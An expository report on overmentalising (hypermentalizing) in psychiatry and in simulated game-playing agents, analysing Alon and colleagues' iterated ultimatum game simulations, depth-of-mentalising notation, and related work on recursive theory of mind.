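# Overmentalising in Humans and Artificial Agents: How Too Much Theory of Mind Can Do Harm

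## What overmentalising is and where the idea came from

Overmentalising means assuming that someone's behaviour involved more reasoning or intention than it did. It is a misuse of theory of mind (also called mentalising), the ability to infer what others believe, want and intend, and to explain or predict their behaviour from those inferences. Clinicians call this error hypermentalizing and study it mostly in psychosis, in which a person may have delusions or hallucinations, and in borderline personality disorder, a condition of unstable emotions and relationships. Since 2023 a few computer scientists and computational psychiatrists have also studied it in simulated players of economic games, where it costs the player money.

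*Schizophrenia and theory of mind* (Frith, 2004) traces experiments on theory of mind to the problem of proving that someone is reasoning about another person's beliefs. An observer can predict what a person will do from the facts alone if the person's belief is true, but has to consider the belief itself if it is false. In 1983 Wimmer and Perner therefore told children about a boy called Maxi, whose mother moves his chocolates without his knowing. By about the age of four, children know that Maxi will look where he thinks the chocolates are. Predicting what Maxi will do takes a single layer of theory of mind, because he is not thinking about the child watching him. But often the person we are trying to understand is also thinking about us, and theory of mind becomes recursive, as I think about what you think about me.

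*(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the recursion with an example. You wave to a friend in the street, and the friend does not wave back. The friend has not seen you, but you cannot know that. You might put it down to an oversight, or you might take it as a snub, which assumes the friend noticed you and ignored you on purpose. You might even suspect a plot, believing that the friend followed you to this street to upset you by pretending not to see you. This assumes the friend also worked out beforehand how you would interpret the missing wave.

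### Counting the levels

The number of layers is the depth of mentalising, written DoM(k). A DoM(-1) agent may have goals and react to events, but it holds no beliefs about another mind. The friend who has not seen you is in that position towards you. A DoM(0) agent models a DoM(-1) partner, as you do when you assume an oversight. Suspecting a snub takes DoM(1), because you are now modelling a friend who has you in mind. Alon and colleagues describe the plot only as a deeper recursion, without numbering it, but by the same count it is DoM(2).

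In general, a DoM(k) agent models its partner as DoM(k-1), and it overmentalises when the partner's real depth is lower than that. The friend in the street is at DoM(-1), so interpreting the incident as an oversight is correct, while interpreting it as a snub overshoots by one level and as a plot by two. If the friend had really snubbed you, DoM(1) would have been the right depth and the oversight interpretation would have been the mistake. On this definition, a depth is excessive only relative to the partner's depth.

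The mathematics shows how a careful reasoner can still go wrong. Let θ stand for one candidate description of the partner, covering what the partner wants and, from DoM(1) upwards, what the partner believes. Let *h* be the history of moves so far. After seeing the partner's latest action *a*, the agent revises its belief *b* by Bayes' rule:

$$b^{t}(\theta_{k-1}) \;\propto\; P(a^{t}\mid h^{t-1},\theta_{k-1})\; b^{t-1}(\theta_{k-1})$$

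Each candidate gains weight in proportion to how well it predicted the action. The weights always add up to one, so the agent divides all its confidence among the candidates on its list. If the real partner is too simple to be on the list, the candidate with the most weight is only the least inaccurate of several wrong descriptions, and nothing in the rule reveals the error. Alon and colleagues emphasise that inference can be optimal in the Bayesian sense and still fail, because the agent has misunderstood its situation.

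Papers number the levels differently. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) build agents out of large language models in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*. Their numbering starts at "ToM-0", an agent that treats its partner as part of the environment. This agent models nobody, so ToM-0 corresponds to DoM(-1), ToM-1 to DoM(0), and so on.

| Depth | Name in Mu and colleagues | Whom the agent models | Reading of the missing wave |
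|---|---|---|---|
| DoM(-1) | ToM-0 | Nobody | None |
| DoM(0) | ToM-1 | A partner who models nobody | Oversight |
| DoM(1) | ToM-2 | A partner who has the agent in mind | Snub |
| DoM(2) | Not used | A partner who anticipates the agent's inferences | Plot |

Mu and colleagues stop at ToM-2, which is equivalent to DoM(1), partly because people seldom seem to reason further. Alon and colleagues simulate an overmentalising player at DoM(2), one level deeper than any fixed-depth agent in the language-model experiments, although both papers number their deepest reasoner 2. This report uses the DoM numbers from here on.

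### Level-k reasoning and mixed-motive games

In what economists call the level-k model, each player assumes that everyone else reasons exactly one step less than they do. Suppose everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. Players who give no thought to the others pick at random and average 50. A player who expects this picks 33, one who expects everyone else to pick 33 picks 22, and one who continues this reasoning indefinitely arrives at 0. Zero is the game's Nash equilibrium, meaning that if everyone picks it, nobody can gain by changing only their own number. But it is a poor guess when the others average 50, because it assumes they did reasoning that they didn't do.

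In AIhub's interview *AI and Theory of Mind* (2026), Nitay Alon, the computer scientist who led the 2024 work, says that people in competitive games usually reason only a step or so deep. He offers two reasons: deeper recursion takes effort, and someone who constantly suspects others of cunning and malice will do badly among people who are telling the truth. The second reason is a conjecture about humans based on simulated agents, and the simulations do not test how human reasoning became limited.

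A strict level-k agent cannot lower its depth of mentalising. If it works at DoM(2), it must treat a simpler partner as a DoM(1) agent, unless its designer has added a simpler candidate to its model by hand. Alon and colleagues list this as a limitation of their own model and mention a possible solution, the cognitive hierarchy model, in which a player expects a mixture of all lower levels. Their simulations can therefore measure how much excess depth harms an agent that cannot reduce it, but not whether an agent that could choose its depth would still choose badly. That question calls for experiments with people.

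The 2024 simulations by Alon and colleagues use a mixed-motive game, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better still by defecting on a partner who cooperates. The game in the simulations is the iterated ultimatum game. In each round, a sender proposes a split of some money, and if the receiver rejects it, both get nothing. The sender wants to give little away but needs the receiver to accept. Players can gain by hiding what they would settle for, so suspicion is sometimes correct. If their interests coincided completely, a deep reasoner could still mispredict its partner, but it would have no deception to suspect. The choice of game therefore partly explains why overmentalising looks like paranoia in this work.

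### Depth, frequency, hostility and certainty

The clinical concept is broader than the formal one. Sharp, Barr and Vanwoerden (2025), in *Hypermentalizing*, define it as making assumptions about other people's mental states that go beyond the observable data. They divide it into five components: being overly concerned with what others think and feel, overinterpreting it, being inflexibly certain about it, acting impulsively on it, and second-guessing one's own mental states. Only overinterpreting resembles reasoning at too great a depth, and even that isn't measured by counting levels. Someone could score high on a scale of these components without reasoning past DoM(0). Because the term covers several different errors, evidence about one may not apply to the others.

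The formal definition describes an error of depth, which can occur without any emotion or ill will, as in the guessing game. Attributing intention too often is a different error, in which a person sees an intention on too little evidence, however many layers that intention has. In *Impaired Recognition of Communicative Interactions from Biological Motion in Schizophrenia*, participants watched two figures made of moving dots of light and judged whether they were communicating. Patients with schizophrenia did worse than healthy participants mainly because they saw communication where there was none. Some suggested that the figures might be talking or using facial expressions, neither of which a point-light display can show.

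Hostile attribution means explaining an act by an intention to harm, so it concerns what the intention is. It is common in people with persecutory delusions. It is easy to confuse with depth because both increase together in the waving example, where the snub is nastier than the oversight and the plot is nastier than the snub. But a reading can be as deep as the plot and still be kind. Suppose the friend noticed that you had spilt coffee down your shirt, guessed that you would hate to know that anyone had seen, and pretended not to see you. The waving example alone therefore can't show whether the depth or the imagined spite would do the damage.

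Being too certain is a separate error. The questionnaire that Sharp and colleagues developed includes the item "My feelings about what my parents are thinking are hardly ever wrong", and a person could agree with it while having only simple ideas about what their parents think. But a person who gives the plot a one-in-fifty chance and waves again has reasoned deeply and come to no harm. Sharp and colleagues describe good mentalising as asking whether a thought or feeling lies behind an act without assuming that one does. Certainty also makes the other errors persist, because someone who is sure of the plot has no reason to wave again and find out.

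All of these are mistakes about the behaviour of someone real. A different mistake is to see a mind where there is none. Bell, Mills and colleagues (2017), in *Rethinking Social Cognition in Light of Psychosis*, observe that delusions and hallucinations commonly involve illusory social agents. One historical patient, James Tilly Matthews, believed that a gang of magnetic spies was persecuting him with an "air loom", and he could identify each spy individually. People with social phobia, by contrast, worry about the thoughts of people who exist. People can also see a mind in a machine. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, used pattern matching to turn users' statements back into questions, and its creator reported that users credited it with understanding. Riehm (2026), in *The Interpersonal ELIZA Effect*, treats this "ELIZA effect" and hypermentalizing as separate constructs, and notes that the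 famous story about ELIZA rests on its creator's own recollection.

The border is not entirely sharp. Frith thought the purest evidence of overmentalising would be paranoid patients who attribute intentions to movement that everyone else sees as mechanical or random, and one of the partners in the 2024 simulations makes its offers at random. Both cases are at the very bottom of the scale, where there is hardly any mind behind the other party's behaviour.

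### From schizophrenia research to simulated players

The idea began in research on schizophrenia, although accounts differ on who had it first. *Mentalizing in schizophrenia is more than just solving theory of mind tasks* traces "hyper-ToM" to Frith's work of 1994, while Sharp and colleagues cite studies by Langdon and others. In a 2004 editorial, Frith argued that patients with paranoid delusions readily ascribe intentions to people, but ascribe the wrong ones. Researchers had spoken of a deficit because patients with schizophrenia often fail theory-of-mind tests. Most of these tests scored answers only as right or wrong, so they could not show whether a patient had failed to ascribe mental states or had ascribed the wrong ones. Frith proposed looking at the kind of error. In the Maxi story, a child without theory of mind would say that Maxi will look where the chocolates really are. An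 overmentaliser might expect Maxi to suspect a trick and look somewhere else.

That problem remains two decades after the editorial. *Mentalizing impairments across 11 psychiatric conditions*, which pools studies that used still pictures, could estimate the size of each group's impairment but not whether the group mentalised too much or too little.

In 2008 Crespi and Badcock placed autism and psychosis at opposite ends of one scale, with mentalising underactive in autism and overactive in psychosis. Langdon and Brock replied in *Hypo- or hyper-mentalizing* that people with psychosis show a mixture of both. If they are right, "too much theory of mind" cannot mean too much of a single quantity, because the same person may be too slow to attribute mental states to others in one respect and too ready to in another.

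Researchers studying borderline personality disorder took up the concept next, using the Movie for the Assessment of Social Cognition, a film-based test that classifies wrong answers as excessive, reduced or absent mentalising. The test does not identify the cause of an error. *Theory of mind in women with borderline personality disorder or schizophrenia* reports the same level of overmentalising errors in both groups, but suggests that in schizophrenia they stem from delusional thinking, and in borderline personality disorder perhaps from a sensitivity to social cues resulting from abuse.

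By then clinicians had a name and a test for the error, but no detailed account of its mechanism. In *Formalising social representation to explain psychiatric symptoms*, Barnby, Dayan and Bell (2023) argued for testing psychiatric theories with mathematical models of how people represent themselves and others.

Barnby and Dayan also joined Alon, who had come to the subject through work on deception. Alon told AIhub that the idea came from asking his son, then about four, to choose between television and a bedtime story. The boy worked out that his father would later use the answer as a threat, so he said he disliked television. In Alon's first model, a buyer feigns interest in the less wanted of two items, and a seller learns to disregard such signals. Alon and his co-authors asked why anyone stops after a step or two if deception and suspicion escalate each other in this way.

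In *Between prudence and paranoia*, presented in 2023 at a workshop on theory of mind in communicating agents, Alon, Schulz and colleagues reported that agents whose depths of theory of mind are well matched show successful deception and reasonable scepticism, while agents whose theory of mind is "too sophisticated" become paranoid and lose trust and reward. The fuller journal version, published in September 2024, adds that the deeper reasoner falsely believes a partner is malicious only when it takes the partner's actions to be intentional. It also describes paranoia as strategic thinking applied to guileless behaviour, which puts the emphasis on where an agent uses theory of mind rather than how much it has.

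Alon describes overmentalising in both ways in *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games*, a summary of his doctoral research that he presented at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He writes that high levels of theory of mind may cause paranoid behaviour. But the two problems he singles out for further work are having the correct model of the other party and adapting one's depth of reasoning to the opponent and the situation, and an agent could solve both without losing any of its capacity to reason deeply. He also suggests, but has not yet tested, that agents may overmentalise because they mistake a cooperative task for a competitive one.

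## A simulated player that is too suspicious to profit

In the 2024 simulations by Alon and colleagues, two computer players play the iterated ultimatum game for 12 rounds. In each round the sender receives one unit and offers the receiver a share of it, $a_S$. The receiver's response, $a_R$, is 1 if it accepts and 0 if it rejects. Each player also has a threshold, $\eta$, the least it is willing to take from a round. The players' utilities, meaning what a round is worth to each of them, are

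$$u_S=(1-a_S-\eta_S)\,a_R \qquad\qquad u_R=(a_S-\eta_R)\,a_R$$

A receiver with a threshold of 0.35 therefore gains 0.05 by accepting an offer of 0.4, and would lose 0.05 by accepting 0.3. Receivers in the simulations have a threshold of 0 or 0.35. Senders have a threshold of 0.1, which lets them offer up to 0.9, or 0.5, which lets them offer up to 0.5. Both players try to maximise their total gain over the game, with each round counting 1 per cent less than the one before. Fairness doesn't count towards this total, and being fooled reduces it only if it costs them money.

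### The players

There are two kinds of sender at DoM(-1), the level that models nobody. The random sender is equally likely to make any offer and takes no notice of the response. The threshold sender haggles in the simplest possible way: it starts at the bottom, offers more after a rejection and stops raising its offer after an acceptance. It does this by keeping a lower and an upper bound on what it will consider:

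$$L^{t}=L^{t-1}a_R^{t-1}+a_S^{t-1}(1-a_R^{t-1}) \qquad U^{t}=U^{t-1}(1-a_R^{t-1})+a_S^{t-1}a_R^{t-1}$$

A rejection raises the lower bound to the rejected offer, and an acceptance lowers the upper bound to the accepted offer. Alon and colleagues describe the first equation as increasing the offer, and offers do climb in their runs, although the equation as written would let the sender repeat a rejected offer forever. The threshold sender has a goal and reacts to what happens, but it has no beliefs about the receiver.

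The other players do have such beliefs, which Alon and colleagues represent with an interactive partially observable Markov decision process (IPOMDP). An ordinary POMDP describes an agent that can't see everything relevant to its decision. The agent assigns probabilities to the hidden facts, updates them with each observation, and chooses the action with the best expected long-run result. In an IPOMDP, the hidden facts include the other player's goals and beliefs. *Monte Carlo Planning method estimates planning horizons during interactive social exchange* (2015) sets up the IPOMDP so that each agent's problem becomes a large but otherwise standard POMDP, and assumes that the chain of agents modelling agents ends after a few steps.

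Senders are at DoM(-1) or DoM(1), and receivers are at DoM(0) or DoM(2). The DoM(0) receiver can work out its best response by averaging over everything the sender might do. The DoM(1) sender and DoM(2) receiver face too many possible futures to do this, so they use an algorithm that samples some of them. Alon and colleagues ran every pairing with 20 random seeds and averaged the results.

### How an offer changes a belief

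All players except the random sender choose by a SoftMax rule:

$$P(a)\;\propto\;\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(a)}{\mathcal{T}}\right)$$

$Q(a)$ is the value the player expects from action $a$, including its effect on later rounds if the player plans ahead. The temperature $\mathcal{T}$ controls how randomly the player chooses. Alon and colleagues set it to 0.01, which makes players very predictable.

*ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) uses the same game with eleven possible offers, in steps of 0.1. Each step up reduces a threshold sender's payoff by 0.1, so at a temperature of 0.01 each offer is $e^{0.1/0.01}=e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times less likely than the one below it. A threshold sender therefore almost always opens with 0. The size of its threshold doesn't affect this first offer, because the threshold lowers the value of every offer by the same amount.

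The DoM(0) receiver considers three types of sender: random, threshold 0.1 and threshold 0.5. It starts by giving each a probability of one third and updates by Bayes' rule. An opening offer of 0 is nearly certain from either threshold type but has a one in eleven chance of coming from the random type, so it lowers the probability of a random sender from 33 to about 4 per cent. An opening offer of 0.1 raises that probability to 99.9 per cent. Alon and colleagues also find that the first offer is usually enough to tell random and threshold senders apart.

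### Up the ladder

Once the DoM(0) receiver has identified which kind of sender it has, it accepts anything above its threshold from a random sender, because rejecting an offer can't improve the next one. If it has a threshold sender, then it rejects offers until they are good enough.

A receiver with a threshold of 0 holds out for 0.5. If the offers climb by 0.1 each round, 0.5 arrives in round 6, and accepting it from then on earns 7 × 0.5 = 3.5. Holding out for 0.6 would earn 3.6 if the sender's threshold is 0.1. But if the sender's threshold is 0.5, the offer won't rise any further, and the receiver will lose a round and earn 3.0. The two types of sender have behaved identically so far, so the receiver would be risking 0.5 to gain 0.1. A receiver with a threshold of 0.35 counts only what it gets above that amount, so 0.5 is worth much less to it, and the risk is worth taking. In the simulations,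 it does demand more.

The DoM(1) sender can anticipate all of this because it simulates the receiver's reasoning. Both players know the starting probabilities, the temperature and every move, so the sender can work out exactly what a DoM(0) receiver believes at each point. Haggling would push the sender's offers up, but the DoM(0) receiver doesn't haggle with senders it believes are random. The DoM(1) sender therefore opens with an offer between 0.1 and 0.4, which a threshold sender would almost never make. Once the receiver has concluded that the offers are random, the sender drops its offer to the minimum and keeps it there.

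The receiver still believes the sender is random when the offers collapse. A random sender is as likely to produce one sequence of offers as any other, so a run of low ones is hardly evidence against randomness. With eleven possible offers, an opening offer of 0.3 is such strong evidence that the sender is random that the receiver would still think this more likely than not even if the sender offered 0 in all eleven remaining rounds. In the version with steps of 0.1 and a temperature of 0.1, Alon and colleagues report that the sender keeps between 40 and 70 per cent more than the receiver expects, depending on the sender's threshold.

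The DoM(2) receiver expects this trick. It considers that it may be facing a DoM(1) sender with either threshold or the random sender, which Alon and colleagues included because the DoM(1) sender's disguise depends on it. If the DoM(2) receiver's own threshold is 0, it disguises itself in turn by rejecting low offers as though its threshold were 0.35. The DoM(1) sender can model only DoM(0) receivers, so it believes it is facing a demanding one and offers more. This works best on the sender with a threshold of 0.5, because the other sender's offers are already higher and hardly change.

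The DoM(2) receiver's extra depth lets it do better than a DoM(0) receiver would against the same sender. But the sender never has to offer more than 0.4, so it still takes the larger share. Alon and colleagues' conclusion that the deeper player always comes out ahead is therefore true of this pairing only in a relative sense.

The same group had already found this escalation in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023). In its model, a buyer walks to either an apple or an orange while a seller watches and then sets prices for a second purchase. A buyer that doesn't model the seller walks 8 steps to an apple only if the apple is worth at least 8 to it, so the seller can charge just under 8. Buyers first feign interest at DoM(1), and sellers first disregard it at DoM(2), which leaves a DoM(3) buyer little room for deception.

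When one fruit is very close, the seller is right to ignore the DoM(1) buyer's choice, because this buyer would take the nearby fruit whichever one it preferred. The seller could still have learned something from a naive buyer's choice. The 2023 market paper warns that reasoning too deeply about a partner can make an agent sceptical of one with nothing to hide, but it does not simulate that mismatch. The ultimatum game simulations include it.

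### Slow to recognise a random sender

When the sender really is random, the DoM(0) receiver needs 2 rounds on average to be convinced of it, and the DoM(2) receiver needs 5. Suppose the first four offers are 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The DoM(0) receiver is convinced after the first offer, because no threshold sender opens with 0.3. The DoM(2) receiver is not, because it expects a DoM(1) sender pretending to be random to offer 0.3 and then something lower. It is convinced only after the offer of 0.7, because a DoM(1) sender would have no reason to offer so much.

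In a note on the 2023 pilot study, Alon and colleagues explain that the deep player classifies random players as sophisticated deceivers, which is the accusing kind of mistake. In the pilot, which had 10 rounds, a temperature of 0.05 and receivers with a threshold of 0, the DoM(2) receiver lost money because it was suspicious of the random sender. It probably did so by rejecting low offers to put pressure on a schemer who wasn't there. Rejecting an offer of 0.2 from a random sender costs the receiver 0.2 and the sender 0.8, and has no effect on the next offer.

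The suspicion lasts only about five rounds. After that, the DoM(2) receiver has the right answer and can play the rest of the game as well as anyone. It makes a much more lasting error when it meets a threshold sender.

### A belief that nothing corrects

The threshold sender opens with an offer of 0. This practically rules out a DoM(1) sender, which would have opened with 0.1 to 0.4 to look random. The only other sender the DoM(2) receiver considers is the random one, which offers 0 one time in eleven. The receiver therefore concludes that the sender is random and accepts any offer above its threshold, which is the best response to a random sender.

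The table shows each receiver's game against the sender with a threshold of 0.5. Both receivers have a threshold of 0. The figures follow from the published rules, with offers in steps of 0.1, and are not simulation averages.

| Round | Offer to DoM(0) | Response | Offer to DoM(2) | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Reject | 0 | Reject |
| 2 | 0.1 | Reject | 0.1 | Accept |
| 3 | 0.2 | Reject | 0.1 | Accept |
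| 4 | 0.3 | Reject | 0.1 | Accept |
| 5 | 0.4 | Reject | 0.1 | Accept |
| 6 | 0.5 | Accept | 0.1 | Accept |
| 7 to 12 | 0.5 each time | Accept | 0.1 each time | Accept |
| Receiver's total | 3.5 | | 1.1 | |
| Sender's total | 3.5 | | 9.9 | |

In round 1, the DoM(2) receiver is offered 0, so it earns the same whether it accepts or rejects. The table shows the case where it rejects. It then accepts 0.1 in every round from round 2 onwards, so the sender has no reason to change the offer. If the receiver accepts in round 1, the sender offers 0 again, and the receiver does even worse.

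Alon and colleagues explain that the receiver stays trapped because its false belief keeps it from seeing evidence against that belief. The receiver has to reject offers to find out that it can influence the threshold sender, but it has no reason to reject them if it thinks the sender is random. Alon and colleagues compare this with the bias against disconfirming evidence that clinicians describe in people with delusions.

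But the receiver would stay trapped even if it did get the evidence. A DoM(2) receiver with a threshold of 0.35 that also believes the sender is random rejects offers of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and sees the offer rise after each rejection. By then, a DoM(0) receiver would be certain what kind of sender it faced. The DoM(2) receiver sees the same pattern but can't identify the sender, because none of the sender types it considers opens at 0 and then raises its offers.

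A poor fit doesn't lower the player's confidence either, because Bayes' rule only compares the candidates on its list. In the table, the DoM(2) receiver gets an offer of 0.1 eleven times in a row. The chance that a random sender would repeat its first offer ten times is about one in 26 billion, and most people would have become curious well before the eleventh offer. One of the repairs the same group later tried was a separate alarm for behaviour that fits none of the player's candidates.

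### Noise and intention

At a temperature of 0.01, an unexpected offer is a strong clue, because players hardly ever do anything by accident. Alon and colleagues also ran the game at a temperature of 1.0. A threshold sender is then only about 11 per cent more likely to open with 0 than with 0.1, so a receiver can learn little about the sender from that offer. With eleven possible offers, an opening offer of 0 lowers the DoM(0) receiver's belief that the sender is random from 33 to 24 per cent, whereas at the lower temperature it lowered that belief to 4 per cent.

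In these noisy games, the DoM(0) receiver can barely identify the sender even when the sender is at DoM(-1), the level it is designed to model. It still mistakes the DoM(1) sender for a random one, but with less confidence. The DoM(2) receiver mistakes the random sender for an erratic DoM(1) sender with a threshold of 0.1. It infers the lower threshold because the offers are too high to come from a sender with the higher one. Alon and colleagues call this interpretation benign because the receiver attributes the strange offers to noise rather than to a scheme.

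These games are the basis for the paper's claim that the deeper reasoner suspects malice only when it sees intention. It describes ambiguous behaviour and perceived intention as together necessary and sufficient for maladaptive overmentalising. The claim has some merit. If someone bumps into you on a shaking train, you blame the train, but the same bump on a stationary train looks deliberate, or at least rude.

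But the claim is stronger than the evidence for it. The DoM(2) receiver is no longer suspicious in the noisy games, but by Alon and colleagues' own definition it is still overmentalising, because it mistakes a sender that models nobody for one that models a receiver. The difference between a malicious and a benign sender is also largely a matter of interpretation, because nothing in the model represents malice. At both temperatures, the senders the receiver considers possible include a DoM(1) sender with a threshold of 0.1, which has the same goals each time. Alon and colleagues report what the players believed in the noisy games but not what they earned, so it is unclear how much the benign mistake reduces the receiver's earnings, if at all.

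The reported games also don't include a receiver that expects deliberate choices from a partner whose choices are erratic, which would be the case closest to paranoia. Both players always know the temperature, so the receiver knows how much of the other's behaviour to attribute to chance. Giving the receiver the wrong temperature could simulate this mismatch, and would separate an error about depth from an error about how deliberately people act.

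### How far this resembles paranoia

Alon and colleagues present the simulations as a possible mechanism for paranoia, in which a player comes to believe that an innocent partner is trying to trick it. This fits the first few rounds against a random sender, but not the trap, where the DoM(2) receiver thinks its partner has no intentions at all and accepts nearly everything it is offered. Alon and colleagues describe this behaviour as docile and as a form of helplessness.

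A persecutory delusion is both hostile and persistent, and each of the receiver's two errors lacks one of these features. In the low-temperature games, its suspicion of the random sender fades within about five rounds, while the false belief that lasts to the end is that the threshold sender acts at random. One could even say that the trapped receiver attributes too little to its partner, since the threshold sender has a goal and responds to pressure. Formally this is still overmentalising, but the content of the belief is closer to the opposite.

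An observer who saw only the receiver's responses couldn't tell whether it was reasoning too deeply or too shallowly. A DoM(0) receiver deceived by a DoM(1) sender also believes that its partner is random and accepts poor offers until the end, but it does so because it reasons too shallowly. The remedy for either mistake would make the other worse.

People don't usually behave like either of them. *Moral Emotions and Social Economic Games in Paranoia* reports that healthy participants in the ultimatum game consistently reject offers they consider very unfair, such as those below 30 per cent. The evidence on schizophrenia is mixed. One study in that review found that patients accepted more unfair offers than healthy participants, as a docile receiver would, but also rejected more fair ones, which a player that only wants money would not do. Other studies found no difference in acceptance rates.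 *Conflict and cooperation in paranoia* predicted, before data collection, that highly paranoid people would reject more offers in this game, as one would expect of someone who sees a hostile motive behind a low offer.

Alon and colleagues predict, among other things, that paranoid people will mentalise too deeply with simple partners and be slow to reduce that depth. These predictions concern the depth that best explains a person's choices, so a docile response could support them as well as an angry one. This makes the theory more flexible and harder to refute from rejections alone.

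The outcome for the partner also differs from paranoia. When a suspicious person refuses to deal with someone honest, both usually lose. In the table, only the DoM(2) receiver, the player that reasons most deeply, loses. The simple threshold sender's earnings nearly triple because the receiver overestimates it. Together the two players earn 11 units, compared with 7 in the DoM(0) pairing, because the DoM(2) receiver rejects only one offer.

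In his interview with AIhub, Alon explains that depth is useful in a hostile environment and harmful in a benign one. The threshold sender is a strange example of a benign environment, because it starts by offering nothing and pays only under pressure. The DoM(2) receiver's loss comes from failing to bargain hard with a stingy partner rather than from distrusting a kind one.

### What the result depends on

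The trap depends on the strict level-k rule, to which Alon and colleagues had already made an exception for the random sender. If they had also made one for the two threshold senders, the receiver could have inferred from the first offer of 0 what kind of sender it faced, as the DoM(0) receiver does, and the extra depth would have done no harm in this pairing.

The DoM(2) receiver already has this information. It models a sender that models a receiver that is wondering whether the sender has a threshold of 0.1 or 0.5. It therefore has a complete description of its actual opponent, three layers down, and could exploit that opponent if it were allowed to use the description. Alon and colleagues make the same point. On this evidence, the DoM(2) receiver loses money because it can't apply a simple model it already has, not because it also has a complicated one.

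The slow recognition of random senders has a different cause. A receiver that knows some senders fake randomness has to wait longer before it believes a sender is really random, even if its list of candidates is complete, so adding candidates would not remove the delay. Whether knowing about deception is worth this delay depends on how many deceivers there are. In the simulations, every type starts out equally likely, so the DoM(2) receiver is as suspicious as if most senders were deceivers.

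The result also depends on the players' selfish utilities. Alon and colleagues left out any dislike of unfairness to isolate the effect of depth, and they acknowledge that other utilities might change the results. Suppose that a DoM(2) receiver refuses anything below 0.3, as many people would. It still thinks the threshold sender is random, but it rejects 0, 0.1 and 0.2 and gets 0.3 from round 4 onwards, for a total of 2.7 instead of 1.1. Against a truly random sender, the same rule would lower its total by about 0.3. A dislike of unfairness would therefore protect an overmentalising player from most of the loss without correcting its belief.

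Alon and colleagues report similar patterns with other thresholds, provided that the two players' thresholds add up to less than 1, and the pilot gave similar results with fewer rounds and a higher temperature. But in all of these variations, senders are at odd levels and receivers at even ones. The DoM(1) sender always faces a receiver at least as deep as it expects, so only the receiver can overmentalise. And because there is no DoM(0) sender, the receiver can only be wrong by two levels. The simulations therefore cover only one size of error, made by the player who starts at a disadvantage, and can't show whether a smaller error would have done less harm.

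## When deeper reasoning about others pays and when it costs

In competitive games, players who reason more deeply about their opponents usually beat those who reason less deeply. In *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013) had simulated agents of different depths play four such games. They call an agent that attributes no mental states to its opponent zero-order, so their first-order agent is DoM(0) and their second-order agent is DoM(1). Agents at DoM(0) and DoM(1) clearly beat shallower opponents, but DoM(2) adds little.

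How much a layer of reasoning about others helps depends on the game. *Negotiating with Other Minds* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2017) found that in negotiations, DoM(0) helps agents only a little, while DoM(1) helps them a great deal. An offer reveals something about what the negotiator wants. A DoM(0) negotiator can work out the other side's interests from the offers it receives, but doesn't consider that the other side may be doing the same. A DoM(1) negotiator does consider this, so it can choose an offer partly for what the other side will learn from it.

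An agent that can choose what others learn can also mislead them. In the 2023 fruit market of Alon, Schulz and colleagues, the DoM(1) buyer takes the fruit it wants less so that the seller will later charge less for the other one. Suppose both fruits are equally close, and the buyer values an apple at 8 and an orange at 5. The buyer loses 3 in value now by taking the orange, so it gains overall if this lowers the later price of an apple by more than 3. The trick stops being worthwhile against a sceptical DoM(2) seller, so a player's gain from an extra layer of mentalising lasts only until the other player catches up.

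A player that doesn't match its opponent's depth of reasoning is vulnerable. Alon and colleagues explain in their ℵ-IPOMDP paper that an agent can't reliably infer the intentions of one that reasons more deeply, because it would need a model of itself from outside its own hierarchy of models.

### The argument that extra depth can't hurt

An agent that reasons deeply about others seems unlikely to have too much theory of mind if it can also simulate shallow partners. It could compare a deep and a shallow model with its partner's behaviour and use whichever fits better. For example, an adult looking for a three-year-old who always hides behind the same curtain can imagine a double bluff, but she can still look behind the curtain.

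The argument can be put formally. Let $\Pi_k$ be the set of policies, or ways of playing, open to an agent of depth $k$, let $\sigma$ be the partner's behaviour, and let $U$ be the agent's expected payoff. The best the agent can do is

$$V_k=\max_{\pi\in\Pi_k}U(\pi,\sigma)$$

If every policy open to a shallower agent is also open to a deeper one, then $V_k\geq V_{k-1}$, because adding options can't lower a maximum. But this assumes that the deeper agent can use the shallower policies and knows when to, that deeper reasoning takes no extra time or computation, and that the partner behaves the same way however deeply the agent reasons.

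### An agent stuck with one model of its partner

A strict level-k agent can't use the shallower policies, which is how the receiver in the ultimatum game came to lose money.

In rock-paper-scissors, this restriction can produce odd results. Suppose a DoM(-1) player plays whatever beats its opponent's last move. If both players have just played rock, it will play paper next. The table shows what strict agents of greater depth would do against it.

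| Depth | Move it expects | Move it plays | Result against DoM(-1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoM(0) | Paper | Scissors | Wins |
| DoM(1) | Scissors | Rock | Loses |
| DoM(2) | Rock | Paper | Draws |
| DoM(3) | Paper | Scissors | Wins |

DoM(0) is the right depth here. An agent that reasons one level too deep loses the round, one that reasons two levels too deep draws, and one that reasons three levels too deep wins by luck, because the moves repeat after three steps. A larger error in depth therefore doesn't always lead to a worse result.

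Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, simulated agents without this restriction. Their simplest agent learns how often its opponent makes each choice and attributes no mind to it, so it is at DoM(-1). The others range from DoM(0) to DoM(3), and each infers from its opponent's moves which of the depths below its own it is facing. Devaine and colleagues had every pair of agents play each of two games 500 times, and compared the agents' earnings after 512 rounds. In hide-and-seek, one player wins if their choices match and the other wins if they differ. In the battle of the sexes, the players do well only if they choose the same option, but each prefers a different one.

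In hide-and-seek, agents gained at the expense of every opponent that reasoned less deeply than they did. We would expect this from the argument for extra capacity when an agent's list of possible partners includes the simple ones. The ultimatum game also had different payoffs and opponents, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that the harm in that game came from the short list of possible partners.

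Even these agents can't represent an opponent of their own depth, so two equally deep agents always misjudge each other. This does harm only if it leads to a bad choice. In hide-and-seek, each agent nearly always decides that the other is exactly one level below it, and neither predicts the other better than chance. But when two DoM(1) agents play the battle of the sexes, one comes to believe that its partner is at DoM(-1) and the other that its partner is at DoM(0). Both are wrong, yet they coordinate well because they behave like two agents of different depths.

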